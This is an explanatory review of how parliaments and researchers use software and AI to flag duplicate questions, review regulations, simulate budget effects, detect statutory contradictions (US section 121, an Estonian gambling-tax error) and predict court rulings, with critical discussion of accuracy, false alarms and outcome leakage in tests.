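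The UK House of Commons uses similarity matching for a simpler job, which is helping staff spot duplicate questions to ministers. Its tool lists earlier questions that are at least 80% similar to a new one. That percentage is a software setting and does not measure accuracy. A member asked about accuracy in August 2026, and the reply in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) gave no figure but said that staff found the tool helpful and remained responsible for reviewing the questions.

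### Reviewing law already in force

Many British statutes oblige ministers to publish reports or to consult certain groups before they act. The government thinks some of these duties are disproportionate, so the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office built an AI tool to find these duties. In April, the attorney general, Lord Hermer, wrote in UK Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) that all departments should use it unless they had a justifiable reason not to. In June, he explained in another answer with the same title that the tool does not indicate whether a duty is useful, which officials have to decide themselves.

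Hermer also wrote that the tool had shown "very high accuracy" on a small set of legislation from several departments, and that the government had since applied it to the wider statute book. He did not say how large the test was or what he meant by accuracy. The most useful figure would be the tool's recall, the share of duties in the legislation that it finds, because officials who receive a list of duties cannot easily tell what is missing.

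Virginia uses software that also proposes changes. Governor Glenn Youngkin launched the review as a pilot in July 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). The state gave a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, a three-month contract worth $150,000. According to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* (2025), the company's tool, Justinian, gathers Virginia's regulations along with state and federal law and divides them into separate provisions. Thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, then identify what the state could change and draft new wording.

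Government Technology reported that the tool would flag regulations that contradict a state statute, as well as redundant rules and wording that agencies could improve. Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, told Reason that the tool finds the law that authorises each regulation and checks whether that authorisation is still valid. Agencies receive the reports and decide what to cut. Youngkin's order also required agencies to use AI when they review existing regulations every four years.

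Virginia agencies had "streamlined" 35.7% of the state's 335,511 regulatory requirements by January 2026, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026). Most of these reductions came before the AI review. Youngkin had already claimed about 89,000 of the eventual 119,784 when he presented the pilot in July 2025. There seems to be no public figure for how many of the remaining 31,000 or so the AI found, or for how many of its suggestions agencies rejected as wrong.

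The count is also a rough measure of what people gained. An agency could earn partial credit for loosening a rule, as when Virginia cut the required training for cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000. Other large reductions came from dropping references to long technical documents, many of which agencies no longer enforced. Cary Coglianese, who directs the Penn Program on Regulation, doubts that removing text nobody reads brings much economic benefit. He also wants governments to test several models, or variants of one, and to monitor their performance more rigorously as the consequences become more serious.

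### Calculating what a rule will do

The French National Assembly has its own microsimulation tool for taxes and benefits, which its in-house team LexImpact began building in 2019. *From Paris* explains that members need quick estimates for their amendments during budget debates, but the government can take weeks to reply. The simulator runs on OpenFisca, an open-source program that contains French tax and benefit rules as code.

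To test an amendment, the user changes a number in the current rules. An example in *French State Budget Simulation API*, LexImpact's software package, sets one rate of a social contribution on earnings to 6.8%. The program runs the old and new rules on the same sample of households, multiplies the difference for each household by the number of real households it represents, and adds up the results.

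The effect on the budget is the sum over all sample households of *w* × (*N*ₙₑᵥᵥ − *N*ₒₗ𝒹), where *w* is the number of real households each sample household represents and *N* is what the household pays the state minus what it receives.

The program also accounts for how one rule affects another. Suppose a sample household represents 1,000 real ones with earnings of €50,000 each, and an amendment raises a social contribution by one percentage point. Each household pays €500 more. But if it can deduct the contribution from its taxable income, and its top rate of income tax is 30%, its income tax falls by €150. The state therefore gains €350,000 from these households instead of the €500,000 a member might work out by hand.

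The quality of the results depends on the sample. The team gets its tax data through CASD, a French centre for secure access to confidential data. CASD's *Leximpact* lists eleven datasets for the project. Anyone can see results for fictional "test households" and for the whole population, while members of parliament get more detailed figures on the budget. Slides from the Assemblée nationale list the team's calculations as one source for analysing a proposed measure, alongside the government's impact assessment and public reports. A second LexImpact simulator shows how changes to municipal funding would affect each of France's 36,000 municipalities.

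Like EUROMOD, the simulator assumes that people do not change their behaviour. The Conseil d'analyse économique, a council of economists that advises the French prime minister, considers this assumption sometimes questionable, for instance because a reform may lead more people to claim a benefit. If parliament raised a housing supplement from €20 to €100 a month, some families who had never bothered to apply would do so, and the supplement would cost more than the simulator calculated.

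The Conseil d'analyse économique (2022) therefore recommends strictly separating the study of how a reform redistributes money between households, for which the arithmetic alone is suitable, from estimates of its effect on the budget, which should also include changes in behaviour. By this standard, a member can rely more on the simulator's figures for who gains and loses than on its figure for the total cost.

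Some reforms are hard to simulate even if we assume households do not react. *Budget et niveau de vie des ménages*, the Institut des politiques publiques' June 2026 evaluation of the French budget, left out a change to employers' social contributions, partly because its effect on households depends on assumptions about how wages are set. An employer who pays lower contributions might raise wages, hire more people or keep the money, and the tax code does not determine which.

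The institute's own model, Taxipp, also uses OpenFisca. A guide from the Institut des politiques publiques (2019) describes an earlier version as static, meaning it leaves out changes in behaviour, except for indirect taxes such as those on goods. Duchesne, Dutronc-Postel and colleagues (2026) published a validation of the current model in *Note de Validation TAXIPP*. Validation usually involves comparing a model's totals with real ones, such as the income tax the state collected. A close match is good evidence that the code and the sample reproduce the present system, but it does not show how people would respond to a new one.

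LexImpact is experimenting with AI to detect when a law changes and flag the numbers in the simulator that may need updating. A person still has to verify the flagged numbers, because legal texts are complex and the software could confuse figures from different contexts. The Italian Senate reports using AI more directly, to make predictions and simulate scenarios when it evaluates public policies. It describes these simulations as fast and accurate but gives no figures to support that.

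## How does software find a contradiction in the law, and how well?

Software can look for contradictions by running the law as coded rules, by comparing a bill with past court judgments, or by having a language model read the texts. Coded rules give the same answer every time, but they only reveal a conflict between readings that someone has thought of and coded. The other two methods take far less preparation, but trials of them have been small. One used ten Italian bills, and another used a single Estonian mistake.

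### A couple who sell too early

Lawsky (2026), in *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, uses section 121 of the US tax code, which lets home sellers exclude some of their profit from taxable income, as an example of a statute that requires different results for the same facts. Four of its rules create the problem:

- A single person who has owned and lived in the home for two of the past five years can exclude up to $250,000.
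- A married couple who file a joint tax return can exclude up to $500,000 if, among other conditions, both have lived there for two years.
- A couple who do not meet those conditions can exclude the sum of what each spouse could have excluded if single.
- People who sell early because of a new job, their health or unforeseen circumstances get a smaller exclusion, in proportion to the time for which they did qualify.

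Suppose a man has owned and lived in a house since 1996. He marries on January 15, 1999, and his wife moves in. Exactly a year later he sells the house because her place of work has changed. He meets the two-year test, but she has lived there for only 12 of the required 24 months.

For early sales, the U.S. Code (2011) reduces "the dollar limitation under paragraph (1) or (2) of subsection (b), whichever is applicable". One reading reduces each spouse's limit separately, so the husband keeps his full $250,000, the wife gets half of hers, and the couple can exclude $375,000. The other reading starts from the joint limit of $500,000 and reduces it once. The result then depends on whose time in the house counts, which the statute does not specify.

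| Time counted when reducing the joint limit | Exclusion | Compared with separate limits ($375,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The wife's 12 months | $250,000 | $125,000 less |
| The husband's time, up to 24 months | $500,000 | $125,000 more |
| The average, 18 months | $375,000 | The same |

Borchuluun Yadamsuren, Steven Platt and Miguel Diaz of Loyola University Chicago used this couple as their test case in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*. They describe the conflict as one between $500,000 and $375,000, but their program calculates $250,000 because it counts the wife's shorter period.

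The maxims that lawyers use to settle conflicts do not help here. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, explains that Congress enacted section 121 all at once, at a single level of detail and as a single scheme, so neither reading can rely on a later, more specific or higher rule. That left the choice to the tax authority, the IRS (2002), whose final regulations reduce each spouse's limit separately. An example in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR, *Reduced maximum exclusion for taxpayers failing to meet certain requirements*) describes this same couple and allows them $375,000.

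The rule applies to sales from December 24, 2002. It implements changes that Congress made in 1997 and 1998, so the question had been open for at least four years. Marks adds that the choice is hard to challenge because it usually favours taxpayers, and American courts generally hear challenges only from people whom a rule has harmed.

### Prolog, Z3 and Catala

The two readings are easy to compare once someone has written them as formulas. Let *h* and *w* be the number of months for which the husband and the wife qualify, each capped at 24.

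- Separate limits: $250,000 × (*h* + *w*) ÷ 24
- Joint limit: $500,000 × *m* ÷ 24, where *m* is the shorter, the longer or the average of *h* and *w*

If *m* is the shorter or the longer period, the readings differ by $250,000 × |*h* − *w*| ÷ 24, or about $10,417 for each month of difference between the spouses' qualifying periods. The readings always agree if *m* is the average. They also agree whenever *h* and *w* are equal, as they are for a couple who both moved in a year ago.

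Translating the law into these formulas is the hard part. Jonathan Protzenko, a Microsoft researcher who worked with Lawsky to turn section 121 into code, told Communications of the ACM that the section has "like nine layers of exceptions". With that many conditions, a person can easily overlook a combination of facts that causes a problem, but a program can search for it.

In the programming language Prolog, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the software works out what follows from them. Yadamsuren and colleagues wrote rules for both readings and had the program calculate the amount under each and flag any difference. An extension that solves for unknown numbers also let the program search for conflicts without being given a couple's details. In one conflict it found, both spouses had owned and lived in the home for ten years, but one of them had last used the exclusion 23 months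 earlier. The exclusion was $489,583 under one reading and $479,167 under the other.

Z3 is a theorem prover that takes a set of conditions with unknowns and looks for values that satisfy all of them, or for a proof that no such values exist. Lawsky entered the conditions of section 121 and had Z3 look for facts on which the two readings give different amounts. She also varied what the statute leaves open, such as whether to count time in days, months or years. Yadamsuren and colleagues reproduced the results, and in one case the two readings gave $251,027 and $251,370. These figures fit spouses who qualify for 366 and 367 days, a case that someone choosing tests by hand would be unlikely to try.

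A proof that no such facts exist rules out a conflict between the coded readings for every couple the formulas cover, whereas a hundred successful test cases would rule it out only for the hundred couples tested.

These programs have to keep the two readings separate because, in standard logic, a contradiction lets you prove anything. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Suppose a program contains both "the limit is $375,000" and "the limit is not $375,000". The first statement implies that either the limit is $375,000 or the couple owe no tax, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. The second statement rules out the first part, so the program can conclude that the couple owe no tax.

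Lawyers can often resolve apparent inconsistencies that software would report as contradictions. Lawsky writes that such an inconsistency in law simply means that people need further guidance. Marks notes that if one provision requires a payment of $10 and another requires $20, a lawyer can read the first as a minimum, so that paying $20 satisfies both. A program that encodes both as exact amounts will report a contradiction.

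Catala, the programming language designed with lawyers, lets programmers write a general rule and its exceptions in the same order as the statute, but they have to specify which rule prevails when several apply. If they enter both readings of section 121 without ranking them, the program stops with an error when it reaches a couple to whom both apply, instead of applying one of them.

Lawsky wants this because programmers have no authority to decide what the law means. If the IRS had never settled the question, a company writing tax software would have had to choose between the readings, and its customers would probably not have known there was a choice. She wants Congress, the courts or the responsible agency to resolve the conflict, and the code to follow their decision. Until then, she wants the code to show where there are alternative readings.

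But Catala, like Prolog and Z3, gives no warning about a reading the programmer never considered. Someone who codes only the separate limits will get a program that runs without errors and always gives $375,000 for our couple.

Marks suggests using Catala while a law is still in draft. This is easiest for a new, self-contained law. Most tax bills change a few words in an existing statute, and somebody would have to code the surrounding provisions before testing those words. Marks adds that after enactment, the code could help officials decide which points most need guidance.

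### GPT-4o and the coded rules

In November 2025, Yadamsuren and colleagues published a comparison of coded rules with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best ones. They gave GPT-4o the text of section 121 with three different prompts:

1. A request to find any inconsistencies.
2. A hint that two rules both apply in a particular situation and sometimes give different outcomes.
3. A question about whether the phrase "whichever is applicable" is inconsistent.

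GPT-4o found the known conflict only with the third prompt, which pointed to it. With the second prompt, it reported a different conflict, about people who had sold another home within the past two years. Adding the Prolog rules to the prompts did not raise the score, and the successful answer then left out the provision that adds the spouses' separate limits together.

The final Prolog program found the conflict every time it arose and reported none for a couple who fully qualified. Repeated runs gave identical results. However, the two sides of the comparison had very different help, so these results don't clearly show that coded rules work better.

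GPT-4o had drafted the first version of the Prolog code, and that version contained only the separate limits. It could not detect a conflict because it had nothing to compare them with. The team then had GPT-5 compare the code with Lawsky's published programs, which already contained both readings, and corrected four faults. Besides the missing reading, the code had:

- reduced the exclusion for some people who had passed the two-year test,
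- ignored how long a person had owned the home and when they had last used the exclusion, and
- let one spouse's history qualify both of them.

The program therefore reproduced a conflict that Lawsky had already found, and mapped the range of facts on which it occurs. A statute that nobody has analysed would have no finished program for comparison, so a lawyer would have to catch such faults by reading the code.

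The scoring may also have been too strict with GPT-4o. Given the Prolog rules and the general request, it described in one answer a conflict between the rule for early sales and the rule that adds the spouses' limits together. The evaluator scored this as wrong, although Marks describes the real problem in nearly the same terms, as uncertainty about how those two provisions interact. Another evaluator might have accepted the answer, but only one person scored the answers. The team also ran each prompt only once, so the reported success rate of 33% is very weak evidence.

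The more lasting difference is that coded rules are repeatable. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, points out that formal programs behave exactly as expected if the specification is precise enough, while language models are probabilistic. But an error in the specification will recur just as reliably.

### Comparing a bill with past judgments

Coded rules are harder to use for checking a bill against a constitution, because constitutions contain broad terms such as equality and dignity. Researchers at the University of Bologna instead compare bills with past decisions of the Italian Constitutional Court. Their tool gives each bill an "index of unconstitutionality". According to slides by Palmirani (2025), in *AI in Parliament to Support the Legislative Process*, the Chamber of Deputies was evaluating the tool in June 2025.

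Corazza, Bresciani and colleagues, in *Unconstitutionality Prevention in Bills*, describe how the tool works:

1. A model converts each article of the bill into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The calculation also takes in the provisions that the article cites.
2. The software does the same with the court's judgments and scores how similar each one is to the bill.
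3. It selects the ten most similar judgments.
4. It calculates what share of them found a law unconstitutional, giving more weight to the most similar ones.

The formula for the index *R* is

*R* = (*s*₁*I*₁ + *s*₂*I*₂ + … + *s*₁₀*I*₁₀) ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀)

where *s* is a judgment's similarity to the bill, and *I* is 1 if the judgment found at least one provision unconstitutional and 0 if it did not.

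Suppose we use three judgments instead of ten. The closest, with a similarity of 0.9, struck down a law; the next, at 0.6, upheld one; and the last, at 0.5, struck one down. The index is (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.4 ÷ 2.0 = 0.70. An earlier version by Palmirani, Corazza and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Unconstitutional Index of Italian Bills*, did not weight the judgments by similarity at this step. It used the fraction of judgments that struck down a law, which here would be two out of three, or 0.67.

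The similarity score measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether the bill has the same defect. For example, if the court strikes down a rule that children must take their father's surname and a deputy introduces a bill to abolish the rule, the bill will closely resemble the judgment. This will raise the bill's index even though the bill cures the violation. A deputy who sees 0.70 may well mistake it for a 70% chance that the court will strike down the bill.

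The formula also returns a number even when all ten judgments are irrelevant. The court rules only on laws that somebody has challenged, so its record overstates the risk for ordinary laws that nobody would contest. To turn the index into a probability, researchers would have to compare the scores of many bills that became law with what the court later did, a comparison Corazza and colleagues did not make.

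The index also depends on which judgments the software can choose from, but the published description of them is confusing. Corazza and colleagues write that they extracted 2,979 judgments with at least one verdict of unconstitutionality. If this were literally true, every *I* would equal 1, and every bill would score 1 whatever it contained. The wording is probably a translation error, because the accompanying list contains types of proceedings, not outcomes, and another list includes outcomes in which the court rejected the challenge. Palmirani and colleagues also describe choosing judgments by type of proceeding and keeping those in which the court found no violation.

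If the dataset contains both outcomes, a bill with ten randomly chosen judgments would score roughly the share of judgments that found a violation. A deputy would need to know that share to tell whether 0.40 is high or low. For 2024, Corazza and colleagues give a share of 32%, while Palmirani's slides give 44.5%, perhaps because they count different kinds of decision. The team also dropped cases that the court declared inadmissible, which tends to raise the share.

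Corazza and colleagues tested only whether the tool finds the right judgments. An expert in constitutional law chose ten bills on subjects such as end-of-life decisions, drug penalties and animal protection, and listed the most important precedents for each. The researchers then tried three similarity measures and calculated the recall of each, which is the share of the expert's precedents that it found.

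| What the software compared | Recall in the top ten | Recall in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| The bill's articles with the court's full reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| The subject of the parliamentary committee with the court's keywords | 0 | 0 |
| The bill's articles with the court's own abstracts | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Even the best method missed about half the precedents. The comparison with the full reasoning probably failed because it averaged the similarity of every article with every paragraph, so dozens of procedural passages outweighed a single highly relevant one. The committee descriptions were too broad to distinguish between bills.

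Scores varied widely around the average of 0.51. The software found all the expert's precedents for a bill on children's surnames. That bill amended the civil code, which groups related topics under informative headings. The software found none for the bills on drug penalties and on term limits for elected officials. Both made small changes to technical laws, and the term limits bill had only one substantive article, with one explicit reference to the law it changed. This kind of software has very little text to compare when an amendment is only a few words long, even though such an amendment can raise a serious constitutional question.

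The software also tended to miss the newest judgments, including those on end-of-life decisions and on employees' rights after dismissal. This is a serious weakness in a legal tool because a recent judgment may have replaced the older ones the software found. A deputy could get a low score based on case law the court has since abandoned.

Corazza and colleagues did not calculate precision, explaining that they had no complete list of relevant judgments. This is puzzling, since precision only requires judging which of the ten results for each bill are relevant, and their expert had done that. A complete list is needed to calculate recall. The expert later accepted some of the software's suggestions that were not on the original list, so the list was incomplete and the true recall could be higher or lower than 0.51.

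Those extra suggestions are the best argument for the tool. A parliamentary lawyer who uses it as a search engine and ignores the index may find a useful judgment they would otherwise have missed. The test used a small embedding model that was already several years old, so a newer one might find more.

### Asking a language model about an Estonian tax law

Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, accidentally stopped taxing online casinos in December 2025. Its Gambling Tax Act lists what is taxable in one section and the rates in another. Clause 5 of the list covers both remote games of chance and remote games of skill. But the amending law, *Hasartmänguseaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025), set the 2026 rate at 5.5% of the "skill game" amount under clause 5. Online games of chance therefore stayed on the list but had no rate.

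The MP Tanel Tein said that a finance ministry comment had added the word for "skill game" to the bill in September, a correction had removed it in November, and the version for the second reading had restored it, according to ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, blamed parliament. Parliament's chancellery later dismissed an adviser, as SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep* (2026) reported.

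A person found the mistake. SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026) reported in January that Aivar Kokk, a member of the parliamentary committee, had disclosed it. On February 10 the Riigikogu passed a correction that deleted the word, as the current text of its *Gambling Tax Act* (2009) shows. But the correction only took effect on March 1 and was not retroactive. SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026) reported that about €4 million in revenue was at risk. The operators owed nothing for January and February, so Estonia could only encourage them to pay voluntarily, SBC News (2026) reported in August.

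Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, read about the mistake and wondered whether AI would have caught it. He gave Claude and Gemini the existing law and the amendment and asked whether there were inconsistencies. Both found the problem immediately, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, a newsletter article based on his account.

This result is better than GPT-4o's on section 121 because Ilves did not point to the faulty phrase, but the task was also easier. The models only had to notice that one provision covered two kinds of game and another covered only one. Finding the American conflict requires working through several exceptions and calculating the results. Newer models have also handled planted errors well when the instructions were clear, as in the tax cases in *Solving versus Verifying*.

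But Ilves already knew that the bill contained an error, which nobody in parliament knew in December, so he chose the right two texts and knew which answer to look for. If a model had listed 15 possible problems, he could have picked out the real one at once, while a parliamentary adviser would have had to investigate all 15. The article doesn't give the model versions or the number of other problems the models reported. If the chatbots could search the web, they may also have found news reports about the mistake. A fairer test would run every bill from a parliamentary session, including those without errors, through the models and count all the warnings.

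Ilves then built something close to that, a website called Apsakaleidja that analyses the draft bills the Riigikogu publishes as open data. He made it in a single day, with an AI coding tool and three or four hours of adjustments. It looks for inconsistencies, missing references, ambiguous wording and unintended consequences in each bill, and rates the risk of each problem. The prime minister shared it within two hours of its release. Officials told Ilves they had already used it to find and correct slips in bills they were working on, though there seems to be no count of these.

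Ilves calls the tool a rough beta. The model rates risk in response to a very simple prompt about how serious a problem is, and he admits that some of the "high risk" warnings are "very pedantic". A missing comma could therefore get the same rating as a missing tax. Users who keep finding trivial problems marked "high risk" may start to ignore the warnings.

The checker also reads only the draft bill, not the existing law that the bill would change. It might still have caught the gambling error, which Ilves found by comparing the two, because the bill itself contained a clue. Its lines setting the rates for 2027, 2028 and 2029 refer to the whole amount under clause 5, without the word for "skill game". A careful reader of the bill alone could have asked why the rate for 2026 was different.

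People understandably missed this. The bill made 50 numbered changes to the Gambling Act alone, and it put the 2026 rate in a separate section from the later ones because it was amending an earlier amendment. Language models are well suited to this kind of comparison because they don't tire over a long document. But if real errors are rare, people may spend so much time checking the models' other warnings that they miss the important one.

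### False alarms when conflicts are rare

Suppose a collection of laws has 1,000 provisions, of which 10 conflict with another rule. A checker detects 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 provisions. It will find 9 conflicts and miss one, but it will also give about 50 false warnings. A vendor could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 90%, even though only about 15% of the checker's warnings would be right.

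Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct warnings much more than finding more conflicts would. If the checker found all ten conflicts, the share would rise only to about 17%. If it still found nine but flagged 1% of the sound provisions instead of 5%, it would give about 10 false warnings alongside the 9 correct ones.

A tool whose warnings are usually wrong may still be worth using. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each warning, all 59 will take about ten hours, which is little time for finding nine conflicts before they become law. The tool is less worthwhile if many of the true conflicts are trivial, or if each warning requires the lawyer to research how courts have interpreted two provisions.

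The example also understates the difficulty, because a conflict usually involves a pair of provisions. A thousand provisions form 499,500 pairs. If the checker compared every pair and wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would produce about 25,000 false warnings. To keep false warnings down to 50, it could wrongly flag only about one pair in 10,000.

Developers can reduce the number of comparisons by checking only pairs in which one provision cites the other. If each of the 1,000 provisions cites three others, there are about 3,000 pairs to check, and a 5% error rate gives about 150 false warnings. This search would still cover the American and Estonian conflicts, because the rule for early sales refers to the limits in subsection (b), and the Estonian tax rate refers to clause 5. But it would miss a conflict between a fisheries bill and an old harbour act if neither mentions the other, and human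 drafters are also most likely to overlook conflicts of this kind.

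## Can AI predict how a court will rule?

AI can predict the decisions of some courts better than a simple rule of thumb can, but usually by a smaller margin than published scores suggest. Most researchers have tested AI on accounts of cases that courts wrote after deciding them, and these accounts often reveal the result. Few tests avoid this problem, and those that do are small. In one of the best, a model correctly predicted the winner in 82% of the cases in one US Supreme Court term, compared with 76% for a crowd of human forecasters.

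### Building and testing a predictor

Researchers usually build an outcome predictor in four steps:

1. They collect decided cases and choose an input text for each, such as a summary of the facts.
2. They label each case with its outcome, for example "win", "loss" or "other".
3. They train a model on most of the cases, so that it associates features of the texts with the outcomes.
4. They run the model on cases they held back and compare its forecasts with the court's decisions.

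The model can be very simple. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, the study of British employment tribunals, Joe Watson and colleagues trained a model that splits each text into three-word phrases and gives every phrase a weight for each outcome. "Claimant failed to" counts heavily towards a loss, and "unauthorised deduction from" towards a win. The model adds up the weights and predicts the outcome with the highest total. With a large language model, a user can skip the training step, describe a case and ask who will win.

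The score also depends on which cases are held back for testing. Researchers often shuffle all their cases and hold back a random fifth. Stiglitz, who built a model of the US Supreme Court, instead trained it on earlier terms and tested it on a later one. Cases from the same term share influences such as the public mood and relations between the justices, so a model trained on some of them and tested on others has information a real forecaster would not.

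### Early results and simple rules

In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that their software gave the right outcome for 79% of 584 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They had balanced the sample between the two possible outcomes, so guessing would have scored 50%. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), an article on French custody rulings that also reviews the field, notes that critics got lower scores when they applied similar methods to more cases. In 2019, neural networks scored up to 82% on about 11,000 cases.

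In real caseloads, the two sides rarely win equally often. The US Supreme Court chooses its cases and mostly takes those where it sees a plausible reason to reverse the lower court. According to Zambrano, someone who always predicts a win for the petitioner, the side that asked the court to hear the case, is right nearly 68% of the time. Adam Feldman, who writes a legal statistics newsletter, gives a historical figure of 66% or more.

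In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman reported about 70% accuracy on some 28,000 Supreme Court cases, only two points better than always predicting that the petitioner wins. The comparison may be unfair to them. The court now decides fewer than sixty argued cases a year, so their data must go back a long way, and petitioners may have won less often then.

Lawyers do not always predict rulings better than a simple rule does. In a 2004 study by Theodore Ruger and colleagues, legal experts correctly predicted the winner in about 59% of cases, while a small decision tree was right in 75%.

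### Accounts written after the decision

The main objection to this research is that most of it doesn't predict anything. The input text usually comes from the published judgment, and a judge who has decided to reject a claim tends to describe the facts in a way that supports the rejection. A lawyer advising a client before the hearing doesn't have that text.

The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, is an extreme example. In 2017, Octavia-Maria Șulea and colleagues reported accuracies of 97% and 98.6% on about 126,000 of its decisions. Zambrano explains that the court words its decisions differently depending on the result. When it rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" ("whereas, according to the ground of appeal"). When it overturns the lower court, it writes only "alors que". A program that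 detects the three extra words can identify the result without any information about the dispute.

Masha Medvedeva and colleagues tested the objection in 2021 by training models on documents that the European Court of Human Rights had produced before judgment. These models performed worse than models trained on texts from the judgments. Watson and colleagues consider this valuable evidence but point out that the models may have performed worse for two reasons. The earlier documents do not reveal the result, and they may also lack legitimate information that came out later and influenced the court.

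### 33,158 employment claims

British researchers can rarely get the forms that workers and employers file before a hearing, so Watson and colleagues used published judgments in their July 2026 study and tried to measure how much their wording revealed about the outcome. They took 33,158 claims from 13,253 employment tribunal judgments. For each claim, the models received a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts that averaged about 80 words or parts of words. Language models had written both, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summaries.

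An expert used the full judgments to label the outcomes of 1,128 test claims. Two law doctoral students who specialised in employment cases then forecast the outcomes from the same short texts that the models received. The students and the other reviewers looked for text that gave away the outcome, and at least one of them found some in 289 of the test claims, about a quarter. Most models did better on those claims.

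The team next had DeepSeek, a language model from China, examine the 5,000 phrases that the simple model used. It flagged 200 of them (4%) as likely to reveal the result. The team then trained and tested the simple model with and without those phrases.

| Forecaster | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases deleted from the test cases | 0.609 |
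| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |
| Model with only the 200 phrases | 0.561 |
| Doctoral students with the same short texts | about 0.51 |
| DeepSeek, with five example claims | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek, without examples | 0.47 |

Claimants lost 48.8% of the claims, so always predicting a loss would score only about 0.22. The 200 phrases alone provide about 85% of the full model's improvement over that baseline. This strongly supports the objection, because a model can score respectably, and beat two trained lawyers, mainly by spotting phrases that hint at the result.

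But a model retrained without the phrases scores less than one point lower. The two results are compatible because many phrases carry overlapping information. A claimant who "failed to" prove something may also have brought a type of claim that usually loses, so a model without the phrase can still use the type of claim. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable as training data if researchers check them for wording that gives away the outcome.

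That conclusion depends on whether DeepSeek flagged the right phrases, which is doubtful. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently checked 30 phrases, 20 that DeepSeek had flagged and 10 that it had not. They agreed with each other on 73%, while DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The retrained model may therefore still have been using giveaways that DeepSeek missed.

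DeepSeek also seems to have flagged some innocent phrases. "Unauthorised deduction from" is part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, which a worker would know before the hearing. If such claims often succeed, a forecaster can fairly use that fact, so the score of 0.561 is partly legitimate and the experiment overstates the leakage.

The comparison with the students is also a poor test of legal skill. The model had trained on 32,030 claims with known outcomes, while the students had only a short summary of a dispute they would normally study from a full file.

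### Answers printed in the document

Some tests include the answer in the document's text. Court registries publish millions of decisions with labels such as the type of court or the form of the ruling, which makes the decisions easy to turn into tests. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) used a simple program to check tests built from five European registries. The program only looks for the possible answers in the first 1,500 characters of each document. This keyword search scored 96% at telling apart two kinds of Dutch legal document, against a baseline of 50%.

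He then hid the label names and asked nine language models the same questions again. Qwen3 32B's score on the Dutch task fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's score hardly changed, so a strong model may be able to do the task without the label names that weaker models rely on. The original test didn't show this difference because almost every model scored close to 100% when the names were visible.

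These tasks involve classifying documents. Only the French part of the benchmark requires models to identify the outcome of a case. Ovcharov gave them the facts without the ruling and had them choose among seven outcomes. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest at 44%, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common outcome, but its lead over the next model could have been due to chance.

Most of these cases came from the Court of Cassation, where Șulea's team had reported scores of 97% and more. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the outcome categories differed and Ovcharov's models had no training on the court's past decisions. The task is also hard because the Court of Cassation reviews whether the lower court applied the law correctly, so the facts of the dispute are a poor guide to how it will rule.

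### Models that have already read the result

Large language models pose another problem. Their training text may include news reports about the case a researcher asks them to predict, so they may repeat the reported outcome even if the researcher removes the ruling from the prompt.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much this matters. They split a model's written reasoning into separate claims and checked when each claim became public. They also ran the model repeatedly with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one moved the forecast. Their measure of leakage is

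(|*φ*₁|*ℓ*₁ + … + |*φ*ₙ|*ℓ*ₙ) ÷ (|*φ*₁| + … + |*φ*ₙ|)

where *φ* is a claim's influence on the forecast, and *ℓ* is 1 if the claim became public after the forecast date and 0 if it did not. Suppose three claims have influences of 5, 3 and 2, and only the last is too recent. The leakage is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

They applied this with Qwen3.5-35B to two tasks. The first was forecasting the rulings in 100 US Supreme Court cases, as of a date between the oral argument and the decision. The second was ranking shares by their returns at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

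| Method | Court cases: score (leakage) | Shares: score (leakage) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore later events | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.704 (26.0%) |
| Add a web search limited to earlier dates | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.724 (73.3%) |
| Search, then discard claims that are too recent | 0.818 (5.9%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |

Discarding leaked claims made the share rankings much worse but barely changed the court forecasts. Zhang and colleagues infer that legal forecasts rely mostly on precedents and statutes, which are public long before a decision. The web search row also shows that a date filter is unreliable, partly because websites update old pages.

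The court scores make the predictions look more accurate than they are. Each score is 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, averaged over the cases. Answering "50%" every time scores 0.75, and if petitioners won 68% of these cases, answering "68%" every time scores about 0.78. The model's 0.815 is therefore only slightly better than a score that requires no knowledge of the individual cases. The scale also keeps the differences between methods small.

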